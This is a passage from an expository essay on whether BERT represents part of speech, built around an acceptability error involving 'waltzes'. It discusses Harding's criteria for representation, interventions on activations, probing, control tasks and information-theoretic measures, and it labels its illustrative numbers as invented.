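CoLA also contains a natural test of the pattern. The first sentence in the development file, "The sailors rode the breeze clear of the rocks", is labelled acceptable, and it is the sailors who end up clear of the rocks. "Breeze" can be a verb, but not after "the". A model that rejects sentences because of this pattern should reject this one too, while a model whose only problem is confusing nouns with verbs should accept it.

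### More than one cause

The table treats each explanation as complete, but several could be true at once. If d is the classifier's score for "acceptable" minus its score for "unacceptable", the probability of "acceptable" is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and the model accepts the sentence when d is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d would be 0.9 for an ordinary sentence of this length, that the unusual pattern lowers it by 0.7, and that a wrong part of speech lowers it by a further 0.5:

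| Version | d | Probability of "acceptable" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | −0.3 | 0.43 | reject |
| Only the unusual pattern | 0.2 | 0.55 | accept |
| Only the wrong part of speech | 0.4 | 0.60 | accept |

Removing either problem changes the label, so each is necessary for the error and neither is sufficient. An experimenter who tried only "minuets" would conclude that the part of speech was responsible, and one who tried only simpler patterns would blame the pattern. If the two effects were larger, the model might still reject the sentence with either problem removed, and both would wrongly look irrelevant.

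The experiment should therefore record the scores as well as the labels. It should also use several fine-tuned copies of the model. Copies that differ only in their random starting points can classify a sentence near the boundary differently, so an explanation of one copy's error may not apply to another's.

### A category or facts about particular words?

Suppose the researcher gets the clearest possible results. The model rejects the original sentence but accepts it with "minuets" or "two waltzes", and the larger set of dance names shows the same difference. The model could still produce these results from facts about particular words, without having a category of verbs and putting "waltzes" in it.

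In ordinary text, "waltzes across" probably follows a subject such as "she" far more often than it follows "danced". A model that had learned this pattern could judge "danced waltzes across" odd without grouping "waltzes" with "eats", "runs" and other verbs. "Two waltzes" is a common sequence, so adding "two" could remove the oddness. "Minuets" seldom comes before "across" at all, so the model would have learned no strong association between "minuets across" and a preceding subject. "Polkas" and "tangos" appear in similar contexts to "waltzes", and the model could have learned about each word separately.

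Simple word statistics can predict acceptability as well as neural models do, without anything that corresponds to a noun or a verb. *Do we need neural models to explain human judgments of acceptability?* compares several methods of predicting how native speakers judge English essays by non-native writers. Neural models' predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.527, and those of a 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the three before it, at 0.528. This doesn't show that BERT works in the same way. Word statistics may also be less useful on CoLA, because learners' essays contain many misspellings and linguists' examples normally do not.

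A category, unlike a stored fact about one word, would be shared by many words. If BERT has a category of verbs, the activations of "waltzes", "eats" and "runs" should have something in common that affects later layers in the same way for all three. Test sentences provide only indirect evidence of this. If the pattern holds even for dance names that were very rare in the training data, stored facts about each word become a less likely explanation, because the model had little opportunity to store any. But every test sentence that changes the apparent part of speech also changes a word or its neighbours, and therefore the statistics. To avoid this, an experimenter has to keep the sentence the same and change the activation of "waltzes" inside the model.

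### Explaining an error and explaining competence

Even if BERT rejected this sentence because it assigned a word the wrong part of speech, its reliable judgements across many constructions might not depend on parts of speech. Conversely, those judgements could depend on parts of speech even if this error had another cause.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 sentences and gets 850 right. It decides 20 of them with a check for surplus verbs, which relies on parts of speech, and the rest from stored facts about word sequences. The "waltzes" sentence could be one of the 20, rejected because the check counted a noun as a verb. The researcher's explanation would then be correct, but removing all part-of-speech information from the model would change at most 20 of its 1,000 judgements.

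A model could rely on parts of speech for 800 of its judgements and still make an error for another reason. For example, it could correctly treat "waltzes" as a noun but reject the sentence because, in its training data, a path phrase rarely describes the subject of a verb like "danced". The errors that researchers have recorded on questions like "What do you think I ate?" could well be similar.

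The two claims therefore need different evidence. The claim about the error depends on whether the model would have accepted the sentence if it had treated "waltzes" as a noun. Finding that the model treated it as a verb is not enough, because the model might have rejected the sentence anyway because of its pattern. The claim about competence needs evidence from many sentences, including ones the model judges correctly. If a model's CoLA score fell sharply when it lost part-of-speech information, that would support the claim about competence, but it would not show why the model misjudged the sentence with "waltzes".

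The claims are not completely independent. As Harding describes it, an incorrect representation causes the rest of the system, working as usual, to process a word as something it is not. Saying that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb therefore assumes that BERT has a usual way of processing verbs and applies it to at least some other words. So the researcher's explanation implies that BERT relies on categories to some extent, though this could be confined to a small part of what the model does.

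## What would it mean for BERT to represent part of speech?

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. In that sense BERT has a representation of "waltzes" at every layer, whether or not it distinguishes nouns from verbs. Harding uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something inside a system that helps to explain its behaviour. Such an explanation supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, for example that BERT would have accepted the sentence if it had not represented "waltzes" as a verb. These claims are about a component of the model and don't imply that BERT is aware of anything. Harding aims to state them precisely enough that an experimenter could in principle test them.

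### Splitting the model at a layer

The tests start by dividing the model at an activation, such as that of "waltzes" at the sixth layer of BERT-base. The upstream part is everything that produces this activation, from the tokenizer to layer 6. The downstream part is everything after it, layers 7 to 12 and the acceptability classifier. Harding writes s for the input, h(s) for the activation and S(s) for the output, which here is the model's probabilities for the two labels. A task D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The activations for all the inputs in the task form a pattern, h(D), which may or may not represent a property Z, such as part of speech.

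In the simplest case, the downstream part receives only h(s). In BERT, layer 7 also receives the activations of the other seven tokens. Self-attention in earlier layers has already mixed information between tokens, so the activation of "danced" or "across" may contain information about the category of "waltzes". Changing only the activation of "waltzes" leaves that information in place.

### Three criteria

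Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Layer 6 meets the Information criterion if the activations of nouns differ from those of verbs systematically enough to predict the category of a word in a new sentence. It meets the Use criterion if the later layers rely on this difference when the model judges sentences. The last layer can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. The activation of "waltzes" in that layer may carry plenty of information about its part of speech, but this information cannot affect the label because the classifier's only input is the first token's activation.

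BERT can misrepresent a noun as a verb only if the noun can receive an activation that later layers process the way they process the activations of verbs. If the activations of nouns and verbs did not differ, BERT would not represent the two categories at all, so it could not confuse them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Harding wrote that if we explain a model in terms of representation, misrepresentation is what explains its failure on a particular input. In the later version, Harding calls misrepresentation one source of failure. The weaker claim is better, since BERT could represent every word of the "waltzes" sentence correctly and still reject it because of its unusual pattern.

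### Task functions

Harding draws these criteria from conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. The main example is the account in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which centres on task functions, the robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised in a system. As Harding describes it, a component represents a property if it carries information that correlates with the property and this information helps to explain how the system performs its task function. Whether a representation is incorrect depends on that function.

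A neural network's task function is easier to identify than an animal's, because training optimises an explicit measure. But BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning optimise different measures, and any grammatical categories in BERT probably come from pretraining. Harding lets the experimenter stipulate the task, which avoids having to decide which training matters. The conclusion then holds only for that task, so BERT might represent part of speech when it predicts words but not when it judges sentences.

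On Shea's account, misrepresentation can arise when the upstream part malfunctions, or when it works normally on inputs unlike those it learned from. If "waltzes" had appeared almost only as a verb in BERT's training data, treating it as a verb in Harding's sentence would be the second kind of error. Some philosophers, including Karen Neander, would usually deny that such errors count as misrepresentation.

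Because theories differ on such points, Harding calls the criteria building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. But Harding adds that language model researchers could, in practice, treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

### Measuring the information

A probe g takes in an activation and outputs a probability for each category. Harding calls it successful if its average loss on examples outside its training set is below some threshold. The quantity that matters for the Information criterion is the mutual information between the category and the activations:

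I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the category, which measures how uncertain it is before one sees the activation. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(Z | h) exactly, but a probe sets a limit on it. The probe's expected loss equals H(Z | h) plus a penalty for the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

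I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct category a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The activations must then carry at least 0.85 bits about the category. A probe that does badly proves much less, because another probe might find information that the first one missed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, concludes that experimenters should try many different probes before deciding that information is absent.

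Shea also requires that a system could exploit the correlation, which means the correlation must hold across a range of cases and not by coincidence. Harding argues that a successful probe shows both, because it predicts the categories of words in examples it was not trained on.

Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern. A single activation has no mutual information with anything, because it doesn't vary, and it is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Harding therefore defines the information in one activation relative to a probe, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

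−H(g(h(s)))

With two categories, this ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives each a probability of 0.5, to 0, when the probe is certain. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is −0.47 bits. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is true. If a probe is certain that "waltzes" is a verb when it is actually a noun, the activation is still as informative as it can be relative to that probe.

### Removing the information

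To find out whether BERT uses part-of-speech information, an experimenter has to remove it, leave the rest of the activation alone and see whether the output gets worse. This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers extract a word's category, if they do. We know every multiplication they perform, but not which ones, if any, deal with nouns or verbs.

Harding's solution is to use probes as proxies for the ways in which the downstream part could decode the category. An intervention a satisfies what Harding calls the "ablate" condition if it makes every successful, plausible proxy less certain:

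H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) for every such g

The word "every" guards against false negatives. Suppose that BERT encodes the difference between nouns and verbs twice in the same activation, in two separate groups of numbers. A probe trained on either group would succeed. If an experimenter scrambles only the first group and the later layers use the second, the output won't change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that BERT does not use part of speech.

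The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same activation carries information about many properties. Harding's example is a BERT that must choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". An experimenter removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT stops preferring the correct verb. But the intervention has also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so the result may have nothing to do with number. The "control" condition is meant to rule this out. For every other property Y and every successful proxy for it,

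D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

If we take this condition literally, no intervention on part of speech could satisfy it. Every word with the Penn tag for plural nouns is a noun, so an intervention that makes probes' predictions uncertain about whether "waltzes" is a noun must also disturb a probe for Penn tags. Harding accepts that the condition needs relaxing. In practice, an experimenter would control for a limited list of properties, drawn from the explanations worth considering, and could compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Harding suggests that if two properties are inseparable, it may be indeterminate which one the model represents.

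An intervention that satisfies both conditions is an ablate intervention. BERT uses part of speech on a given sentence if such an intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way", meaning in a way that reflects the loss of the removed information. A referee gave Harding the example of a model that predicts "is" with a probability of 99% and "are" with 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead predicts "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its output is worse, but it still gets the number right, so the change doesn't show that it was using information about number.

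Yetman describes a similar contrast for parts of speech. If a model loses its part-of-speech information and then only has trouble telling dogs from horses, that information did not play the role the experimenter supposed.

An acceptability classifier outputs only the probability that a sentence is acceptable, which is far less detail than a word predictor gives. We therefore have to look at which sentences an intervention affects to judge whether it did the expected kind of damage. Losing part of speech should make BERT worse at rejecting "the gardener planted grow in the garden", which has a verb where a noun belongs. It should matter less for "Kim persuaded it to rain", which is wrong because of its meaning. If BERT gets equally worse at judging both, the intervention has probably disturbed something besides part of speech.

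### Correcting the category

A correction has to push the activation towards a particular category instead of merely making the category uncertain. Let q be the distribution the experimenter wants the proxies to predict. An intervention satisfies the "modify" condition if it brings every successful proxy closer to q:

D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s))) for every such g

If an intervention also satisfies the control condition, Harding calls it a modify intervention. A modify intervention is "correct" if q is the true distribution, which for "waltzes" gives "noun" a probability of 1. An activation misrepresents a property if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. So if the researcher's explanation of the "waltzes" error is right, correcting the activation at the relevant layer must raise the probability that BERT gives to "acceptable".

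The invented numbers below show how the conditions differ. Two successful probes decode the category of "waltzes", and a third decodes whether the word is plural.

| Intervention | "Verb", first proxy | "Verb", second proxy | "Plural" | Ablate condition | Modify condition, towards "noun" | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 | | | |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | met | met | met |
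| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | not met | not met | met |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | not met | met | met |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | not met | met | not met |

B fails because it leaves the second proxy unchanged. C reverses both proxies' predictions without changing their confidence, so it corrects the category without removing information. D does the same to both proxies but also destroys the information that "waltzes" is plural.

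A only removes information, but it also counts as a correction, because it raises the probability of "noun" from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.5. When a model has the wrong category for a word, making it unsure is an improvement. This is one reason to test Use on sentences that the model judges correctly, as Harding recommends, and to keep the sentences it misjudges for testing misrepresentation.

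Harding's definition also covers cases that most people wouldn't call mistaking a noun for a verb. Suppose the proxies already gave "noun" a probability of 0.8, and raising it to 0.95 made BERT accept the sentence. The definition would count the original activation as misrepresenting the word, even though every proxy already classified it as a noun. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a procedure that avoids this problem. In their example, a model wrongly predicts a plural verb for a singular subject. The experimenter first checks whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, and only then shifts the activation towards singular to see whether the verb changes. For the "waltzes" error, the equivalent check is whether the probes classify the word as a verb before the correction.

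The definition can also miss cases where the model mistakes a word's part of speech. "John danced waltzes the across room" is unacceptable because of its word order, but a model might reject it only because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting the category could then lead the model to accept the sentence. Because that makes the output worse, the definition would not count the original activation as a misrepresentation. Harding notes that a wrong category usually but not always harms performance. The definition is therefore suited to explaining errors, but it would undercount misrepresentations in a survey of all sentences.

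### Which probes count as proxies?

Every condition above refers to the plausible proxies for the downstream part, so whether BERT counts as representing part of speech depends on which probes we include among them. If we include too few, we may leave out how BERT actually decodes the category. If we include too many, an intervention has to disrupt decoders that BERT could never implement.

Harding proposes two constraints and treats both as open to revision. First, a proxy should be linear, with the form softmax(W h(s)), where W is a matrix of weights. BERT's later layers are not linear, but there is some evidence that even highly non-linear networks decode properties linearly. Second, a proxy should be as small as possible, which rules out a probe if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well.

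These constraints don't settle which probes belong to the set. Harding calls this an open problem and says that theory and experiments on particular models will have to refine the answer. Meanwhile, experimenters can train several successful probes and treat them as a sample from the set. This takes little extra computation because they can reuse the same activations for each new probe. But a claim that BERT ignores part of speech would then hold only for the kinds of decoding that the sampled probes cover.

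Simple probes have another advantage, according to Yetman. If a small linear probe can read some information from BERT, it is reasonable to say that BERT, a much more complex network, could use that information too. Interventions are needed to test whether it does.

### Is talk of representation a mistake?

Harding uses the term "error theory" for the objection that all such explanations are misleading. An error theorist accepts explanations of BERT at two of David Marr's three levels, the computational (inputs and outputs) and the implementational (the arithmetic), but not at the algorithmic level between them.

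Harding replies that one can't state this objection without an account of what representation would be. This reply makes the error theory testable, though it doesn't refute it. If no activation in BERT met the criteria for representing part of speech, the error theory would be right about this property. That negative result would be hard to establish because the set of proxies is open. A positive result would be easier to interpret if the controls were good.

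Yetman uses an example from Shea to argue that a higher-level explanation can be useful even if the network's arithmetic accounts for every output. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A neurobiological account would differ for each trip, but one in terms of the squirrel's goal and its sense of space covers them all. Similarly, the 73,728 numbers that BERT computes for one eight-token sentence may explain one label, but not what that sentence has in common with others. This is a good reason to want an explanation in terms of categories, but it doesn't guarantee that a true one exists.

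Yetman argues against the sceptical view that language models are something like enormous look-up tables, which pair stored inputs with stored outputs, by citing cases where models succeed on new inputs. In one case, a model called Othello-GPT learned to continue games of the board game Othello from transcripts alone. Its training games left out a quarter of the game tree, the set of possible sequences of moves. When tested on ordinary games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without the gap.

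This rules out a literal table of games, and BERT's above-chance scores on unfamiliar CoLA sentences rule out a literal table of sentences. Less literal versions of the table explanation are still possible. Millière and Buckner cite later research suggesting that Othello-GPT learned a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Yetman also accepts that behaviour alone never proves representation. A driver without a map could reach a school by taking every second right turn, and BERT could similarly judge many new sentences from stored facts about shorter word sequences. Answering the sceptic therefore requires evidence from inside the model.

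Some authors require much more than this for something to count as a representation. Millière and Buckner cite Krakauer (2025) for the view that representation requires conscious, deliberate thought about things that are not present, as in planning and imagination. They set this view aside and follow the mainstream accounts, which treat representation as an empirical matter. The choice of definition matters little for the "waltzes" explanation, which requires only a category that later layers act on and that can be the wrong one.

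### What makes an activation wrong?

It is harder to tell whether interventions can show that an activation is wrong, and Millière and Buckner disagree with Harding's approach to this question. They argue that probes and interventions can establish that an activation carries information and affects the output, but not that it is the sort of thing that can be correct or incorrect. They use the standard example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state simply represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

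The same problem arises for BERT. Suppose that "eats", "runs" and "waltzes" in Harding's sentence all produce one kind of activation. We could say that this activation represents verbs and is wrong about "waltzes", or that it represents "verb, or noun that resembles one" and is right every time. Successful correction doesn't show which description is right, because changing the activation could change the label under either one.

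Many philosophers answer this by appealing to function. On this view, a state represents what selection or learning shaped it to detect, and it is wrong when something else triggers it. Millière and Buckner think Harding's third criterion becomes useful for diagnosing errors only once a theory of this kind is in place. They credit David Chalmers with the related point that any good theory of content must allow for error, but the possibility of error does not determine what a state represents.

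Harding has part of an answer. The stipulated task comes with a measure of good and bad outputs, and on Harding's account a representation is incorrect because it leads to incorrect behaviour. But the incorrect behaviour here is a wrong label for a sentence, which doesn't by itself imply that the activation was about verbs. Millière and Buckner are therefore right that something more has to determine what the activation represents.

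Part of speech is a fairly easy case for a theory based on function. Millière and Buckner argue that learning to predict the next word favours internal states that track words' grammatical roles. BERT learns to predict hidden words instead, which should have a similar effect. The function also concerns only language, so no one has to explain how BERT could refer to things in the world. But training could have shaped the states to track something narrower or broader than the linguist's noun and verb.

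Other theories might give other answers. Cameron Buckner proposed in 2021 that a state represents whatever it tends to indicate better over time through the system's correction of its own errors. It is unclear how that would apply to a fine-tuned BERT whose parameters no longer change.

According to Yetman, a system represents a feature if some state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions concerns error. Yetman claims that the four are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary. If Millière and Buckner are right, the conditions are not sufficient, because a state could meet all four and still be only a link in a causal chain.

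### Success and redundancy

Yetman also objects to Shea's view that representation is tied to success. Someone who consistently follows a map held upside down will get lost every time, but the map still represents the city and explains where they end up. Similarly, if someone swapped the two output labels of a fine-tuned BERT, the model would use part of speech exactly as before but get most sentences wrong. Removing part-of-speech information might then improve its score. Harding's definition of Use requires the removal to make the output worse, so in that case the model would not count as using the information.

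Harding's framework can handle this case if the experimenter redefines the task so that the swapped labels count as good. Yetman instead looks for any robust behaviour related to the feature, successful or not. For an ordinary BERT, which judges most CoLA sentences correctly, the two approaches will usually agree. They can differ on individual sentences, so an experimenter should record every change in the output, not only those that make it worse.

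Any test by intervention can also miss a cause when another cause would produce the same effect. If a grease fire and a lightning strike would each have burned down a house, preventing only one would not have saved the house, though both were causes. Similarly, removing part of speech from the activation of "waltzes" could leave the label unchanged because another token's activation carries the same information. Yetman replies that a model, unlike a house, can be run again on the same input. The experimenter can intervene on each activation separately and then on both together. If only the joint intervention changes the label, BERT was using the information.

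## Do BERT's activations carry part of speech?

Researchers usually test for part-of-speech information by training a probe to predict each word's tag from its activation. Such probes are highly accurate, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can therefore do well just by recognising the word.

### Training and testing a probe

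The experimenter needs a corpus in which every word already has a tag. The Penn Treebank is a common choice, and its standard training portion has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each sentence through BERT without changing its parameters, and store every word's activation at one layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, average their activations.
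2. Pair each activation with the annotators' tag for that word.
3. Train the probe to give the correct tag a high probability. A linear probe for 45 tags has 34,605 parameters: a weight for each tag and each of the activation's 768 numbers, plus one constant per tag.
4. Apply the probe to new sentences and count how often its most probable tag is correct.

The probe receives one activation at a time. If the words around "waltzes" help the probe classify it as a noun or a verb, BERT's layers must have put information from those words into the activation of "waltzes".

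In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) trained linear probes on BERT's activations before trying to erase the information the probes detected. They also probed activations that BERT computed with a blank in place of the word. The first column of numbers shows the score for always choosing the most common tag.

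| Tagset | Most common tag | Probe, word visible | Probe, word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 fine tags | 13.22% | 90.04% | 77.81% |
| 12 coarse tags | 31.76% | 92.44% | 84.44% |

Each figure comes from a single run. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the probing with the words visible, they got 89.03% and 92.01%, so differences of about a point mean little.

The last column is the best evidence here that BERT draws on context. BERT predicted the hidden word correctly only 57% of the time, yet the probe found the coarse tag 84% of the time. The probe may partly be recognising BERT's wrong predictions, which often belong to the right category, but even those come from the surrounding words. When BERT judges a sentence, however, no word is hidden, so its activations might depend more on each word itself and less on the words around it.

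### The layer pattern

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known early study of where BERT carries this information. As summarised in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020), it found that BERT's layers follow the order of traditional language software: part of speech first, then sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). If so, the category of "waltzes" would be available early, and several later layers could use it.

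De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found that, even for part-of-speech tagging alone, the information was spread over different parts of the network, and they suggest combining layers instead of picking the best one. Probing only one layer may therefore miss some of what BERT carries.

Miaschi and colleagues used the activation of the first token, which the acceptability classifier takes as input, to predict properties of the whole sentence, including the proportion of words with each part of speech. Predictions of these proportions got worse within the first three layers. So information about words' parts of speech need not reach the first token in an easily readable form, even when each word's own activation predicts its part of speech well.

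### What a word list would score

Always guessing the most common tag overall is a weak baseline. A better one is to guess the tag each word had most often in the training sentences. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do not report a score for this baseline, but results on an older model suggest it would be high.

That model is ELMo, a recurrent network that gives each word a fixed vector (layer 0) and then computes two further layers that mix in context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a probe on each layer to predict the 45 Penn tags. The probe was 93.7% accurate on layer 0, which has no information about the rest of the sentence. The comparison with BERT's 90% isn't exact, because this probe was more flexible than a linear one, but a probe can pass 90% without any context.

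A high overall score can also hide complete failure on the words that matter for the "waltzes" explanation. Take 1,000 invented test words, 80 of which are noun–verb homographs, meaning that the same spelling can be either a noun or a verb:

| Test words | Number | Correct by most frequent tag | Correct by a probe that uses context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with only one part of speech | 920 | 920 | 892 |
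| Homographs in their usual category | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Homographs in their rarer category | 30 | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 970 |

Both methods are 97% accurate. The word list mislabels every homograph used in its rarer category, while the other method gets almost all of them right. If "waltzes" was a verb in seven of its ten training examples, the word list would also label it a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room", where it is a noun.

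BERT itself might work somewhat like the word list. If its activations mostly reflected a word's usual category, it would confuse nouns with verbs in the way the researcher in Harding's example proposes. We can't tell from a probe's overall accuracy whether BERT works this way.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to tag words instead of revealing categories that were already in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Waltzes" might always be a preposition, for example, and "the" a plural noun. Because the tags follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

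They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

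The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe does much worse on random tags, which suggests that the activations of words in the same category have something in common.

Selectivity does not show that the common element depends on context. Suppose a model gave every word a fixed vector and placed words that are usually verbs close together. A simple probe could then tag most words correctly and fail on the random tags, so it would be selective, but it would still give "waltzes" the same tag in every sentence.

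Hewitt and Liang also found that simple and flexible probes make different mistakes. The flexible ones often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the annotators had labelled a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes detect the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combine the two. So if a flexible probe labels the noun "waltzes" a verb because of its ending, the mistake may come from the probe, and the model's later layers may still treat the word as a noun.

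Control tasks also change how the layers compare. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored slightly higher because probes recognise words more easily there. They also put a network with random parameters on top of ELMo's fixed word vectors. A linear probe on this network still scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6, so most of the accuracy did not require a network that had learned anything about context.

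Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They object that preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They add that random tags remove ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although a different test had suggested it was the most selective method. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

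### Can an activation hold more than its sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues have a deeper objection to the question that probes are meant to answer. Let S be a sentence, T the tag of one of its words, and I the mutual information between two quantities. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, and processing can lose information but never add any:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. The activations must then contain at least as much information as the sentence:

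I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities are therefore equal. The assumption that different sentences get different activations is mild, because two long lists of numbers are very unlikely to match exactly, although rounding by computers makes a match more likely. The argument doesn't depend on training, so an untrained network that met this assumption would carry just as much information about part of speech.

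Almost any network meets Harding's Information criterion if we count everything that an ideal decoder could extract. The criterion is informative only if we count just what a limited decoder can extract.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a different conclusion about method. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, since any shortfall in the probe leads to an underestimate. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. On English text with 16 coarse tags, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits before seeing anything. This is how much remained:

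| What the probe receives | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|
| Word identity only | 0.64 |
| fastText vector for the word | 0.39 |
| Multilingual BERT activation | 0.23 |

FastText learns one vector for each word from large amounts of text and uses it in every sentence. These vectors remove 89% of the uncertainty about part of speech, and BERT's activations remove 94%. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. A BERT activation also identifies its word, so in theory it can't contain less information about part of speech than the fastText vector. The probes had limited training data and must have failed to extract all of that information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are seldom ambiguous enough for part-of-speech tagging to reveal much about a model.

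But an average over all words understates what BERT may do for ambiguous ones. In the invented example above, 8% of the words were homographs. If each were about equally likely to be a noun or a verb, resolving all of them perfectly would reduce uncertainty by only about 0.08 bits per word, averaged over all words. BERT's advantage over fastText in English is 0.16 bits, twice that. BERT could be resolving almost every homograph, or gaining the 0.16 bits on other words.

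### Replies in defence of probing

The main reply is that ease of extraction matters and the equality above ignores it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous measure of ease. A sentence contains the information that "waltzes" is a noun, but extracting it requires knowledge of English grammar. If a linear probe can find the category in BERT's activations, BERT has already done most of the processing needed to identify it. This is the better way to understand probing when asking whether BERT judges grammar by part of speech, because BERT's later layers, like the probe, are limited in what they can extract.

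*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures how much information about part of speech a learner can extract from a model's activations, given a limited number of examples. With very few examples, the learner got less information from BERT's activations than from the overall frequencies of the tags, because the activations contain too many numbers to learn from so little data. With plenty of English data, it got more from ALBERT, a close relative of BERT, than from the other context-sensitive models. This measure depends on the learner as well as the activations.

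Voita and Titov measure ease by description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the tags. The sender must transmit the tags in as few bits as possible, which the two can do as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without using the activations. With 45 tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Both sides train identical probes on the tags sent so far.
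3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. They retrain on all the tags sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has every tag.

The total is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. Memorising words one at a time needs many examples and gives a long code, even if the final accuracy is high. Without any probe, the tags of the Penn training set would take more than 5,000 kilobits. These are the results for ELMo with a flexible probe:

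| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies for real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because each word always gets the same random tag. The real tags still take fewer bits to encode on that layer, which shows that they are easier to learn.

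The change from layer 0 to layer 1 is the most useful result for our question. The code for real tags becomes 45% shorter, while the code for random tags becomes 71% longer. Mixing in context therefore made part of speech easier to extract and individual words harder to recognise, as one would expect if ELMo's layers group words by category. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second code that includes the bits needed to send the probe's own parameters (85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random tags on layer 1). Accuracy varied across ten probe designs, but code length was stable.

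These numbers come from ELMo, a different network, so they do not apply directly to BERT. But together with the hidden-word results, they make it likely that BERT's activations carry part of speech in a form that is easy to extract and partly depends on context.

### Does the information survive fine-tuning?

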